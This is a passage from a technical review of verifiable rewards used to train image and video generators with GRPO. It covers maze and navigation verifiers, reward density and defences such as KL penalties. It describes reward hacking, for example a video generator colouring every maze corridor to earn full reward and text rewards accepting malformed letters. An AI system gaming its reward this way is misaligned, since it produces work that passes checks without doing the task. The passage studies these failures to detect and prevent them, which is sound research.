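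Checking the rules also works for a moving figure. *Temporal Backtracking Search for Test-time Generative Video Reasoning* (2026) describes a verifier that finds the player in each frame, converts its position to a grid cell and checks every change of cell against the walls. It also detects duplicate players and changes in the player's appearance. The verifier is used to guide a search for better videos, not to train the generator, but the same approach would suit the regular mazes in *Wan-R1*. The verifier needs the layout of the maze but not its solution.

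A reference is more useful when extraction is unreliable. *OmniVerifier-C1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models as verifiers on a benchmark that includes mazes. The models scored between 0.41 and 0.47 on the maze items, and further training hardly helped. Their verdicts were more accurate when they compared a generated image with the correct one than when they judged the image alone. Comparing two pictures is easier than working out whether a path is legal, but the verifier may again reject valid solutions that differ from the reference.

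### What training improved

The reward in *Wan-R1* combines exact match, partial credit for following part of the reference route, and a term for keeping the maze's layout unchanged. The table compares the generators after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with the same generators after reinforcement learning (RL).

| Puzzle | Exact match, SFT | Exact match, after RL | Success rate, SFT | Success rate, after RL |
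|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular maze | 33.3% | 61.1% | 76.4% | 75.0% |
| Irregular maze | 56.9% | 47.9% | 69.4% | 69.7% |
| 3D maze | 65.3% | 94.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| TrapField | 38.9% | 90.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Sokoban | 4.2% | 30.6% | 69.4% | 68.1% |

Exact match rose sharply in four of the five puzzles, but the success rate barely changed in any of them, so the generators learned to take the shortest path rather than to reach the goal more often. Some of the gain in exact match may also come from learning not to cross walls, because a ball that crossed a wall on its way to the goal would still have counted as a success.

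Liu and colleagues' results for irregular mazes contradict their claim that reinforcement learning beats SFT across all maze types and metrics. Exact match fell by nine points, the share of the route completed before the first error fell from 71.6% to 68.4%, and successful routes became longer. If the test set had about 72 mazes, as it seems to have had for regular mazes, the fall in exact match could be due to chance. But exact match on irregular mazes also fell in a separate experiment that trained only on easy mazes, from 83.3% to 79.2% at the easy level, from 66.7% to 45.8% at the medium level and from 54.2% to 20.8% at the hard level.

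The text also says the trained generator completes 68.4% of the route on hard irregular mazes, but the paper's table for that experiment lists 68.4% for the SFT model and 51.6% for the trained generator. The paper does not explain why irregular mazes are the exception. Their curved corridors may make it harder to match tracked positions to the reference, which would make the reward noisier, but nobody has tested this.

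On the other puzzles, the easy-only experiment is the best evidence that the gains carry over to harder cases. Exact match on hard 3D mazes rose from 4.2% with SFT to 91.7%, and on hard regular mazes from 0% to 29.2%. Transfer between puzzle types was much weaker. Generators trained on 3D mazes or Sokoban matched at most 6.9% of the reference routes in the other types. The introduction to *Wan-R1* presents the 51.4-point gain on TrapField as a result on an unfamiliar maze type, but the SFT model in that comparison had trained on TrapField.

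The evidence on unfamiliar textures is harder to interpret. With the familiar TrapField texture, the trained generator matched 90.3% of the routes and reached the goal in 100% of puzzles. With new textures, it matched 0.0% and reached the goal in 1.4%, while the SFT model reached the goal in 38.9% of puzzles with one new texture and 1.4% with the other. In 3D mazes, however, the trained generator still matched 79.2% of the routes with new textures, compared with 43.1% and 50.0% for the SFT model.

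These figures may be unreliable because the paper reports identical results for the trained generator on both new textures, in all 20 cases (four measures on five puzzles). The SFT results differ widely between textures, and separate tests would be very unlikely to agree so completely. One column may be a copy of the other, or both may contain a combined result. If the TrapField collapse is real, it shows that a verifier can score the training videos correctly while the generator learns something that depends on how those videos look.

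Zhu and colleagues include a control that *Wan-R1* lacks, in which they continue SFT until it has made twice as many passes through the data. This separates the effect of the reward from the effect of more training. The table gives success rates on 1,000 test puzzles of each kind.

| Puzzle | SFT, 5 passes | SFT, 10 passes | SFT, 5 passes, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1% | 69.0% | 72.2% |
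| FlowFree | 2.4% | 2.5% | 7.9% |
| Sokoban | 2.9% | 2.7% | 6.1% |

More SFT accounts for nearly half of the improvement on mazes, and the remaining 3.2 points are not much more than chance in the choice of puzzles could produce. On FlowFree and Sokoban, more SFT made almost no difference, so the evidence that the reward helped is stronger there, though the trained generator still failed more than 90% of those puzzles.

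Similarity to the reference changed much less than success did. On FlowFree, the success rate more than tripled, while the F1 score rose only from 42.4 to 44.0. F1 combines the share of the generated solution that is in the reference with the share of the reference that is in the generated solution. *Wan-R1* shows the reverse pattern, in which many more routes matched but arrivals at the goal did not increase. Each generator improved mainly on what its reward measured.

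For Sokoban, Zhu and colleagues report a much larger rise in F1, from 17.6 to 29.4, but the 29.4 must be an error. F1 can't exceed the average of its two components, which they give as 34.0 and 12.5. The F1 for those components is about 18.

Their claim of transfer to new tasks also lacks the necessary comparison. On VBVR, a collection of other visual reasoning tasks, their trained generator scored 60.2, compared with 26.2 for what they call the 5B baseline. That baseline is CogVideoX1.5, a different model from the Wan2.2 generator they trained. The table omits both the untuned Wan2.2-TI2V-5B and their own SFT checkpoint, so readers can't tell how much of the score came from reinforcement learning.

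Zhu and colleagues list "Wan-R1" with a 31.9% success rate on mazes. That is the supervised model from *Reasoning via Video*, so the gap between 31.9% and 72.2% is not a difference between two reinforcement learning methods.

### Robot navigation and the embedding reward

A program can look up the cells and walls of a maze, but a video of a robot walking across a car park has no cells or walls to look up. *Target-Bench* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) contains 450 scenes, 325 for training and 125 for testing, collected with a four-legged robot that an operator steered towards a target such as a chair or a bicycle. The generator receives an instruction and a starting view from the robot's camera, with the target already visible, and must produce the video that the camera would record on the way.

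A 3D estimator recovers the camera's position in each frame of the video. The estimated path is scaled using the real distance the robot covered in the two seconds before the generated part. The main part of the score depends on how close to the target the camera's path ends and how much of it stays within a corridor around the robot's real path. The corridor extends about 0.2 metres to either side at the ends and 0.5 metres in the middle, so a slightly different route can still score well. The end-point score falls to 0.61 at 0.6 metres from the target and to almost zero at 2 metres.

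The score multiplies the two parts, so a generator must do well on both to score highly. One generator that stayed inside the corridor throughout scored almost zero because it ended more than four metres from the target. It probably ended so far away because its camera hardly moved.

Wang and colleagues also ran the evaluation on the real videos of the robot's walks, which ought to score close to 1. The videos scored 0.862 with the estimator VGGT, 0.623 with SpaTracker and 0.291 with ViPE. On average, ViPE placed the end of the walk 1.35 metres from its true position, and the best generated videos scored 0.265 with it, almost as high as the real ones. The rule and the reference were the same each time, so the differences between estimators come entirely from extraction.

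For training, Liu and colleagues use a different reward and give the estimated camera path a weight of zero. They pass each frame through DINOv2 or CLIP, two pretrained vision models that turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images with similar content usually have similar embeddings. The reward compares the embeddings of the generated frames with those of the reference video:

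R = 0.5·R_cos + 0.2·R_temp + 0.3·R_end

- R_cos is the average similarity between generated and reference frames at the same point in time. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.
- R_temp compares pacing. For each moment, it takes the share of the video's total visual change that has already happened, and subtracts the average difference between the two videos from 1.
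- R_end is the average similarity of the first pair of frames and the last pair.

Liu and colleagues call this reward verifiable because it compares the two videos "without relying on a learned judge". Anyone can recompute it, so it is verifiable in the procedural sense. But it uses DINOv2 and CLIP, which are learned models, and it doesn't measure where the camera went. Whether it tracks task success depends on how it scores a plausible wrong turn, such as a smooth walk to the wrong chair.

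Two parts of the formula do little to detect such a turn. Every rollout begins with the same given frame, so the similarity of the first pair is always close to 1. This adds about 0.15 to every reward, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The pacing term measures how quickly the view changes, not in which direction, so a left turn and a right turn at the same speed can score alike. The reward can distinguish them only through the similarity of the later frames, including the last.

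The values below are invented to show what could happen.

| Rollout | R_cos | R_temp | R_end | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct turn, sharp picture | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Wrong turn, sharp picture | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Correct turn, taken later and with a blurred picture | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The video that turns the wrong way scores below an equally sharp one that turns the right way, because its later frames show different things. If the rollouts in a group differ only in direction, the correct one would probably get the higher reward, and the small size of the gap would not matter because GRPO rescales it. But the video with the wrong turn scores above the blurred video that goes to the right place. The reward mixes direction with timing and appearance, and nothing guarantees that direction has the most influence. The vision model may also represent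 two chairs in the same room so similarly that even the last frame separates them poorly.

Researchers could test this with real footage by filming walks to the wrong object in each scene and checking whether the reward scores them below blurred or slower versions of the correct walk. *Wan-R1* reports no such test, but it does report that the trained generator achieved the best overall score on Target-Bench, ahead of the untuned generator and the SFT model. Its average and final position errors were roughly half those of the untuned generator. The evaluation uses VGGT's estimate of the camera path, which was not part of the reward, so these results are better evidence than a rise in the reward would be.

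However, SFT alone produces an improvement of at least that size. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same base generator on their 325 training scenes, the average position error fell from 1.64 to 0.90 metres and the final error from 3.67 to 1.32 metres. Only the difference between the SFT model and the generator after reinforcement learning measures the embedding reward's contribution, and Liu and colleagues do not discuss how large that difference was.

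## How verifiable rewards are still gamed

Reinforcement learning makes whatever earns a high reward more common, so a verifier error that affects few outputs at the start of training can affect most of them by the end. Rule-checking programs have this problem as well as learned judges. A program's rule can accept outputs that don't do the task, and its extraction step can misreport what the picture shows. Even a verifier that makes neither mistake checks only part of what people want from an output, and the rest can get worse.

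### A maze with every corridor filled

The maze reward in VideoRLVR multiplies two scores. One measures whether the drawn line connects the start to the goal, and the other falls when the line crosses a wall. Zhu and colleagues trained the generator with and without a KL penalty, keeping everything else the same. Early in the run without the penalty, the generator coloured in every corridor of a maze. The colouring connected the start to the goal and crossed no wall, so it earned the maximum reward.

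Filling the maze avoids the hard part of the task, working out which corridor leads to the goal. GRPO could reach this result gradually. A line with a few extra branches is more likely to touch the goal than a single line that may take a wrong turn, so it tends to score above its group's average.

The success test appears to have the same gap, because it also requires only a connected path that does not cross the walls. If so, a filled maze would count as solved in the reported success rate.

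A reward that also required the coloured cells to form a single line without branches would reject the filled maze. A program can check this by counting each coloured cell's coloured neighbours, ignoring any behind a wall. The start and the goal must each have exactly one, and every other coloured cell must have exactly two. A filled maze fails at any junction, where a cell has at least three, and at any dead end away from the start and goal, where a cell has only one. The check needs no reference solution. It would also reject a line that enters a dead end and comes back, which is reasonable if the task is to show a route.

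Comparing the picture with the reference route would also expose the exploit. Zhu and colleagues already compute precision, the share of changed pixels that lie on that route. If the route covers 30 of a maze's 100 corridor cells, filling the whole maze gives a precision of about 30%. In the run with the KL penalty, average precision rose from 80.2% before reinforcement learning to 82.1% after. Widespread filling would have lowered the average, so the exploit probably did not become common in that run.

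The evidence for the exploit is a single picture, with no count of filled mazes and no reward curve. It proves that the rule can be exploited, but not how often generators exploit it. Other exploits are possible in principle, such as removing the maze's walls, which Liu and colleagues try to prevent in *Wan-R1* with a separate term for the maze's layout.

### Malformed letters that pass as correct

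In the text-rendering experiment in *Flow-GRPO*, each prompt asks for a sign with certain words on it. A text reader transcribes the generated image, and Liu and colleagues compute the reward as follows:

r = max(1 − Nₑ / N_ref, 0)

N_ref is the number of characters in the requested text. Nₑ is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the transcription into the requested text. The table shows invented results for a sign that should read OPEN.

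| What the image shows | Transcription | Edit distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN, well formed | OPEN | 0 | 1.00 |
| OPFN, well formed | OPFN | 1 | 0.75 |
| OPEN DAILY, well formed | OPEN DAILY | 6 | 0 |
| OPEN, with part of the N missing | OPEN | 0 | 1.00 |
| OPEN, above a row of illegible smudges | OPEN | 0 | 1.00 |

The rule works as intended in every row, but the last two transcriptions leave out a visible fault. *TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes both errors. Developers train text readers to recover the intended words from imperfect images, so a reader often replaces a malformed letter with the likely one and skips text it can't make out. Both behaviors are useful for reading a photographed receipt, but when the reader scores generated images, they lower the edit distance and inflate the reward. Under GRPO, the sign with the damaged N gets the same advantage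 as the perfect one.

*TextPecker* tested how often models notice such faults by asking them to mark malformed characters in generated images. An answer counted as correct if the number of marked characters was within roughly 30 to 40% of the true number. On English images, recall was 15.0% for GPT-5 and 7.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. It was zero for PP-OCRv5, a conventional text reader that isn't built to mark malformed letters. Fine-tuning on *TextPecker*'s labelled images raised the recall of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, from 1.7% to 96.9%. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the fine-tuned model's recall may be lower on unfamiliar kinds of damage.

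The inflated reward did less harm in training than might be expected from these figures. Before reinforcement learning, the image generator FLUX.1-dev malformed an average of 32.8% of its characters on a set of English prompts. Training with the ordinary text reader reduced this to 2.4%, and training with the *TextPecker* reward reduced it to 1.2%. The ordinary reward probably helps because text readers misread badly malformed letters, so it penalises the worst cases, but it stops helping once the text reader can identify a letter despite its defects.

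The *TextPecker* reward weights spelling and letter quality equally. The quality score is 1 minus five times the share of malformed characters, with a minimum of 0, so one malformed letter in a four-letter word reduces it to 0. If that letter also counts as a spelling mistake, the sign with the damaged N scores 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0, or about 0.38, instead of 1.00.

The comparison favours the new reward because the same fine-tuned model supplied the reward and scored the results. Existing benchmarks, which use other readers, gave the *TextPecker* version a higher text score than the ordinary version in seven of nine English comparisons. These scores are more independent, but they can't confirm that the letters are better formed, because those readers tend to miss malformed letters too.

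Part of the improvement is also unrelated to letter shapes. On the FLUX.1-dev prompts, the spelling score rose from 0.602 with the ordinary reward to 0.719 with the full *TextPecker* reward. Matching words individually, which made their order matter less, added 0.042 with the ordinary reader still in place. Replacing the reader added 0.058, and the separate quality score added the last 0.017.

### Correct text in a worse picture

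Training on a reward that measures text accurately can still damage the rest of the image. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, on the text reward without a KL penalty. Text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.94 in 480 training steps. Sample images show the text taking up more and more of the picture, until the requested scene and the variety between images collapsed.

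The verifier may have scored every one of these signs correctly. The prompts asked for a scene as well as words, but the reward gave no credit for the scene. Large letters on a plain background are probably the easiest to read, so they would have a small advantage in many groups, and nothing in the reward offset that advantage.

Wang and colleagues also scored the generator on general prompts from a different test set, where HPS fell from 0.293 to 0.274, ImageReward from 1.06 to 0.82 and UnifiedReward from 3.31 to 3.07. On GenEval, a benchmark that checks the number, colour and position of objects, the score fell from 0.63 to 0.52. The damage therefore extended beyond the trained task. None of these scores measures how far text had spread across the images, and the evidence for that is the sample images. The share of each image covered by text would be a more direct measure and easy to compute.

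Side effects are sometimes milder. *Flow-Map GRPO* (Li, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) applied the text reward to two fast versions of FLUX, MeanFlow and sCM, which make an image in about five steps. It then tested other qualities on a variety of general prompts. DeQA in the table below is a learned score of image quality.

| Generator | Text accuracy | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward | PickScore |
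|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanFlow, before | 0.349 | 5.54 | 4.17 | 0.39 | 2.72 | 21.63 |
| MeanFlow, after | 0.850 | 5.51 | 4.14 | 0.54 | 2.80 | 21.99 |
| sCM, before | 0.490 | 5.47 | 3.75 | 0.58 | 2.67 | 21.50 |
| sCM, after | 0.886 | 5.40 | 3.78 | 0.35 | 2.71 | 21.56 |

Two of the five general scores fell for each generator. Most of these drops are small and could be due to chance, since each result comes from a single training run. The clearest drop is in sCM's ImageReward score. With GenEval as the reward, MeanFlow's DeQA score fell much further, from 4.17 to 3.21, while its GenEval accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.85.

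### Staying close to the reference model

*Flow-GRPO* provides the best evidence that a KL penalty limits such damage. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, with and without the penalty, then scored each version on general prompts.

| Reward | KL penalty | Score on the trained task | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
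| None (starting point) | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| Text accuracy | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Text accuracy | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

For the two verifiable rewards, the penalty prevented most of the loss. Runs with the penalty took longer to train but reached about the same reward as runs without it, and their images were better at that point, which suggests that the penalty does more than delay the damage. Liu and colleagues also report that some prompts still led to reward hacking.

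For video, the evidence is Zhu and colleagues' picture of the filled maze and their statement that a penalty coefficient of 0.04 preserved visual quality. That coefficient is hard to compare with those in other work. They average the squared differences over all the values in the compressed video, whereas the formula in *Flow-GRPO* sums them, so the same coefficient can give penalties of very different strengths.

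The penalty depends on how far the generator has moved from the reference model, regardless of whether the move is good or bad. It should therefore work best against exploits that need a large change. A generator that has learned to draw a single line must change a lot to fill a whole maze, as must one that begins to cover whole scenes with text. The penalty does not discourage a slightly malformed N, because the reference model already produces such letters.

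### Repairing the clipping

*GRPO-Guard* tries to limit the damage by correcting the clip function, which is supposed to stop an update from reinforcing a good rollout too strongly. Clipping depends on ρ, the ratio of a denoising step's new probability to its old one. Because each step follows a bell curve, the logarithm of this ratio has a simple form:

log ρ = −d²/2 − d·z

Here d is how far the update has moved the predicted step, in standard deviations of the added noise, and z is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average of log ρ is −d²/2, so the ratios tend to lie below 1.

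The average log ratio is negative for any two distributions that differ, including those of language models, although Wang and colleagues present the negative average as a difference from language models. Its practical effect depends on the size of the shift relative to the clipping range, which was only 0.0001 in their ordinary runs. If the ratios centre on 0.9998 with a standard deviation of 0.0001, very few reach the upper limit of 1.0001, so clipping rarely restrains the reinforcement of good rollouts. Most are already below the lower limit of 0.9999, where clipping stops the suppression of bad rollouts. In the runs that Wang and colleagues measured, no steps were clipped at the upper limit.

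The correction adds d²/2 back to log ρ, which centres it on zero, and rescales it so that its spread is similar at every denoising step. It also reweights the steps, because the largest gradients were about 20 times the smallest. After these changes, the ratio was about 2.5. The table compares ordinary and corrected training, both without a KL penalty. The FLUX runs use DanceGRPO, a close relative of Flow-GRPO.

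| Generator and reward | Trained task, ordinary | Trained task, corrected | ImageReward, before training | ImageReward, ordinary | ImageReward, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, text | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1.06 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Stable Diffusion, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| FLUX, text | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| FLUX, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.79 | 1.08 |

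The correction kept ImageReward at or above its starting value in three of the four cases. It barely helped in the Stable Diffusion run on GenEval, which was the longest at 1,860 steps. People who compared 100 pairs of images from the text and GenEval experiments preferred the corrected version, both for image quality and overall.

Some of the benefit may come from smaller updates, because the ordinary Stable Diffusion runs used a learning rate three times as high. The comparison also has no run with a KL penalty, so it doesn't show which defence is better. The correction doesn't change the reward, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't remove hacking caused by flaws in the reward itself.

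### Rewarding what the verifier misses

A more direct remedy is to add a score for the neglected quality to the reward. *TextPecker* adds a letter-quality score to catch malformed characters. Hong and colleagues used their ArtifactReward to catch broken objects, and combining it with an object detector raised realism.

Li and colleagues tried a broader addition to the text reward, PickScore. For prompts that request text, they put text accuracy and PickScore on a common scale and weighted them at 0.7 and 0.3. For other prompts, they used PickScore alone. All five general scores then rose for both generators, and sCM's ImageReward went from 0.58 to 0.97 instead of falling to 0.35. Text accuracy reached 0.772 for MeanFlow and 0.857 for sCM, below the 0.850 and 0.886 they reached under the text reward alone.

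This is a good trade-off for someone who wants attractive images with mostly correct text. But PickScore is a learned preference model, so the combined reward has the weaknesses of learned judges again. A rise in the general PickScore is no longer evidence that the generator avoided hacking, because training optimized it directly.

### What held-out metrics can detect

A held-out metric is a score that researchers track but leave out of the reward. If the reward rises while the held-out metric falls, the generator has probably improved at one thing by getting worse at another. If both rise, it may still have gotten worse at something that neither measures.

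When Wang and colleagues trained on PickScore without a KL penalty, HPS rose from 0.293 to 0.329, ImageReward from 1.06 to 1.40 and UnifiedReward from 3.31 to 3.46. But different starting noise now produced nearly identical faces, and body proportions were distorted. *Flow-GRPO* reports the same loss of variety, with outputs converging on a single style.

These metrics could not have detected the loss of variety, because each scores one image at a time. A generator that makes the same attractive portrait for every request can score well on all of them. Detecting the loss requires a measure that compares several images, such as the average difference between outputs for the same prompt.

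Li and colleagues give a numerical example from a separate experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They measured precision, which here means how realistic the images are, and recall, which means how much of the variety in real images the generator covers. With one way of adding random noise during training, precision rose from 0.591 to 0.609 while recall fell from 0.340 to 0.214. Someone who looked only at precision would have seen a small improvement.

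A metric can also miss faults it seems to cover. Hong and colleagues found that models of the same kinds as HPS, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, which are meant to reflect image quality, often fail to score a sound image above a visibly defective one. Stable scores on all three are therefore weak evidence that a generator has not started to produce extra limbs. PickScore and HPS both learn from human preferences, so a generator that exploits an error in one may also raise its score on the other.

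Combining several metrics into one number hides some of this information. Wang and colleagues divide each score by its value before training and average the results, which gives 0.88 for the ordinary text run on Stable Diffusion. But ImageReward has no natural zero, so adding a constant to every ImageReward score would change the average without changing any image. Reading the scores separately is safer, especially when they disagree. In the GenEval run on MeanFlow, DeQA fell by almost one point while ImageReward rose from 0.39 to 0.64, so a team that tracked only ImageReward would have missed the loss.

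The most useful held-out metric for a verifiable reward checks the output by a different method from the reward. For example, measuring precision against the reference route would expose a filled maze that the success test may accept. A person looking at the letters would notice the damaged N, which a second text reader might also transcribe as correct. The metric becomes less independent if developers repeatedly use it to choose between training runs, because they then favour generators that happen to exploit its errors.

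## Density: when partial credit helps and when exact match is enough

A verifier that judges every video correctly can still be useless for training. If every video in a group fails and scores 0, every advantage is zero, so the GRPO update doesn't favor any video over another. In *Wan-R1*, Liu and colleagues call for dense rewards to avoid this.

A reward's density can be measured as the share of groups in which the rollouts do not all receive the same reward. This share depends on the generator, the prompts and the group size as well as on the reward, so the same pass-or-fail test can be dense on small mazes and sparse on large ones.

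The measure fits GRPO because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If the rewards in a group differ, the squared advantages average exactly 1, however far apart the rewards are. If the rewards are equal, the average is 0. The reward's total effect on the generator is therefore roughly proportional to the share of groups with unequal rewards.

A dense reward is useful only if the differences in reward between rollouts reflect progress on the task. A program that gave each video a random number would have a density of 100% without measuring progress.

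### Exact match and precision

*Wan-R1* uses two rewards for the ball's route, which *Reasoning via Video* had introduced as test metrics. Suppose the reference route has n steps, and let cⱼ be 1 if step j in the video matches the reference and 0 if it does not. The exact-match reward multiplies these values:

R_EM = c₁ · c₂ · … · cₙ

One wrong step makes the product 0. The precision reward averages the running products:

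R_PR = (c₁ + c₁c₂ + … + c₁c₂…cₙ) / n

If the first error comes at step k, the sum consists of k − 1 ones followed by zeros, so the reward is (k − 1)/n, the share of the route that the ball completes before its first error. Later steps add nothing to the reward, even if the ball returns to the route.

The table shows an invented group of eight videos of a ten-step maze. All eight fail, each at a different step.

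| First wrong step | Exact-match reward | Advantage | Precision reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −1.53 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.09 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.65 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.22 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.22 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | +0.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | +1.09 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | +1.53 |

The generator learns nothing from this group with exact match, but with precision, the update reinforces the four videos that got furthest and suppresses the other four. This is useful if getting further along the route makes a full solution more likely, but some forms of partial credit reward progress that doesn't make a full solution more likely.

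The main experiments in *Wan-R1* use both rewards, weighting precision at 0.5 and exact match at 0.3. In a ten-step maze, each of the first nine correct steps adds 0.05 to the reward, and the tenth adds 0.35. Liu and colleagues intend the exact-match bonus to make the generator finish routes instead of producing partly correct ones.

Precision also changes the advantages in groups that contain a success. If one video out of eight solves the maze, exact match gives the other seven the same negative advantage, whether they failed at the first step or the last, while precision ranks them. Partial credit could therefore help even when a pass-or-fail reward is already dense, but only experiments can show whether it does.

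### How often a group contains both outcomes

A binary reward, which is always 0 or 1, gives GRPO something to work with only if a group contains at least one success and at least one failure. Suppose each of the G rollouts in a group succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All of them succeed with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group is what remains:

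1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The table applies the formula to success rates measured before reinforcement learning. The three group sizes come from *Wan-R1* (8), Zhu and colleagues (16) and *Flow-GRPO* (24).

| Success rate | Example | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | FlowFree, Zhu and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 33.3% | Exact match on regular mazes, *Wan-R1* | 0.96 | 0.998 | over 0.999 |
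| 66.1% | Mazes, Zhu and colleagues | 0.96 | 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| 98% | Images of a single object, *Flow-GRPO* | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

A binary reward is sparse when a generator nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds, because most groups of rollouts then have equal rewards. It is dense in between. With eight rollouts per group, a generator that fails two mazes out of three produces a group with both successes and failures 96% of the time.

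Larger groups help, but slowly when successes are rare. At a success rate of 2.4%, a group would need about 95 videos per prompt to have a 90% chance of containing both a success and a failure. Zhu and colleagues found that performance on mazes improved with group size up to 16 but little beyond that, while the compute needed to generate the videos kept growing in proportion to group size.

The formula assumes that all puzzles are equally hard, but success rates vary because a longer route or a fuller grid offers more chances to make a mistake. Successes therefore cluster on the easy puzzles, where every attempt in some groups succeeds, while many hard puzzles produce groups with no successes.

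Such bunching always lowers the share of mixed groups for a given average success rate, so the values in the table are upper limits. In the 3D mazes in *Wan-R1*, a generator trained only on easy examples matched the reference route in 41.7% of easy mazes, 0.0% of medium ones and 4.2% of hard ones, an average of 15.3%. At that average, the formula gives a 73% share of mixed groups for groups of eight. Applying it to each level separately and averaging the results gives only 42%.

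The success rates in the table also come from test videos, which differ from training rollouts. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, showed that the random sampler of *Flow-GRPO* adds slightly more noise at each step than the schedule allows, which leaves visible noise in the finished images. The effect grows when the sampler takes fewer steps, as it often does in training. If a verifier misreads some of these noisier outputs, successes will be rarer in training than in tests. Developers can avoid the calculation by recording how many groups have unequal rewards during training, but neither video paper reports this number.

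### A binary reward on mazes and FlowFree

Zhu and colleagues tested how much density matters by replacing their dense rewards with a binary one, which is 1 if the video passes the success test and 0 otherwise. The table shows the success rate during training with the binary reward, then the result of their main run with the dense rewards.

| Puzzle | Start | 200 steps | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | Dense reward |
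|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1% | 67.2% | 68.9% | 70.1% | 71.5% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| FlowFree | 2.4% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 7.9% |

On mazes, the binary reward did about as well as the dense one. The difference of 0.7 points is seven mazes in a test set of 1,000, which could easily be chance. The success rate was still rising steadily when the binary run ended, so longer training might have raised it further. Zhu and colleagues do not publish the same curve for the dense reward, so it is unclear whether partial credit speeds up learning on mazes.

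On FlowFree, 1,000 steps with the binary reward did not improve the generator. The dense reward gives separate credit for keeping the original dots, forming connected regions of one colour, joining the pairs and filling the grid. With it, the generator solved about 79 of the 1,000 test puzzles instead of 25, a difference far too large to be due to chance in the choice of puzzles.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the contrast to density, because successes on FlowFree are so rare that the advantages contain almost no information. This is probably right, but the formula alone does not predict a complete standstill, since up to 32% of groups could have been mixed, with both successes and failures. Much of the difference may be due to successes being concentrated on a few puzzles. If the generator solved one tenth of the puzzles 24% of the time and never solved the rest, the average would still be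 2.4%, but only about 10% of groups would be mixed.

The mixed groups would also carry little information about failures. If all the puzzles were equally hard, about five in six mixed groups would contain exactly one success. The successful video would get an advantage of +3.87 and the other 15 would each get −0.26, so a grid with one cell missing would count the same as a grid of random colours. The KL penalty applies to every group, including those in which all advantages are zero, so in most groups the only effect of training would be to pull the generator back towards its starting point.

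The comparison is imperfect because mazes and FlowFree differ in more than their success rates. FlowFree may be hard to learn from a binary reward for another reason, such as how a single path affects all the others. A cleaner test would use the same puzzle at several levels of difficulty, for example by training on 5×5 grids alone, where successes should be more common. If density is the explanation, the binary reward should start to work on those grids.

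Zhu and colleagues also write that the binary reward fails on Sokoban, but their results table has no row for Sokoban, and no published run backs this up yet. The claim is plausible, because the starting success rate of 2.9% is close to FlowFree's, and at that rate a group contains both successes and failures at most 38% of the time.

### Exact match alone in *Wan-R1*

Liu and colleagues compared rewards on regular mazes, where the generator already matched a third of the reference routes after SFT. Their table includes a run rewarded by a vision-language judge and two runs with rewards computed from the route.

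| Training | Exact match | Success rate | Precision | Step deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only (the starting point) | 33.3% | 76.4% | 60.6% | 10.3 |
| Exact-match reward | 58.3% | 75.0% | 79.3% | 4.4 |
| Exact match and precision | 61.1% | 75.0% | 78.6% | 5.2 |

Rewarding exact match alone raised exact match by 25.0 points. Adding partial credit brought the gain to 27.8 points but left the other measures the same or slightly worse. Precision ended higher in the run without the precision reward.

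The percentages imply 72 test mazes, probably 24 at each of three difficulty levels, since results by difficulty mostly move in steps of 1/24. The generator matched 24 routes before training, 42 after training with exact match alone, and 44 after training with both rewards, so the evidence for partial credit on this puzzle is a difference of two mazes.

A difference of two mazes is too small to show whether partial credit helps. The evidence would be strongest if the two generators had the same result on 70 mazes and only the one trained with partial credit solved the other two. Even then, if each generator were equally likely to win each of those two mazes, one or the other would win both half of the time.

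The paper also reports no repeated runs, and changes unrelated to density raised the score too. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.1 increased the number of matched routes from 44 to 48, twice the gain from partial credit. Generating the training videos with 50 denoising steps instead of 30 increased it from 44 to 45.

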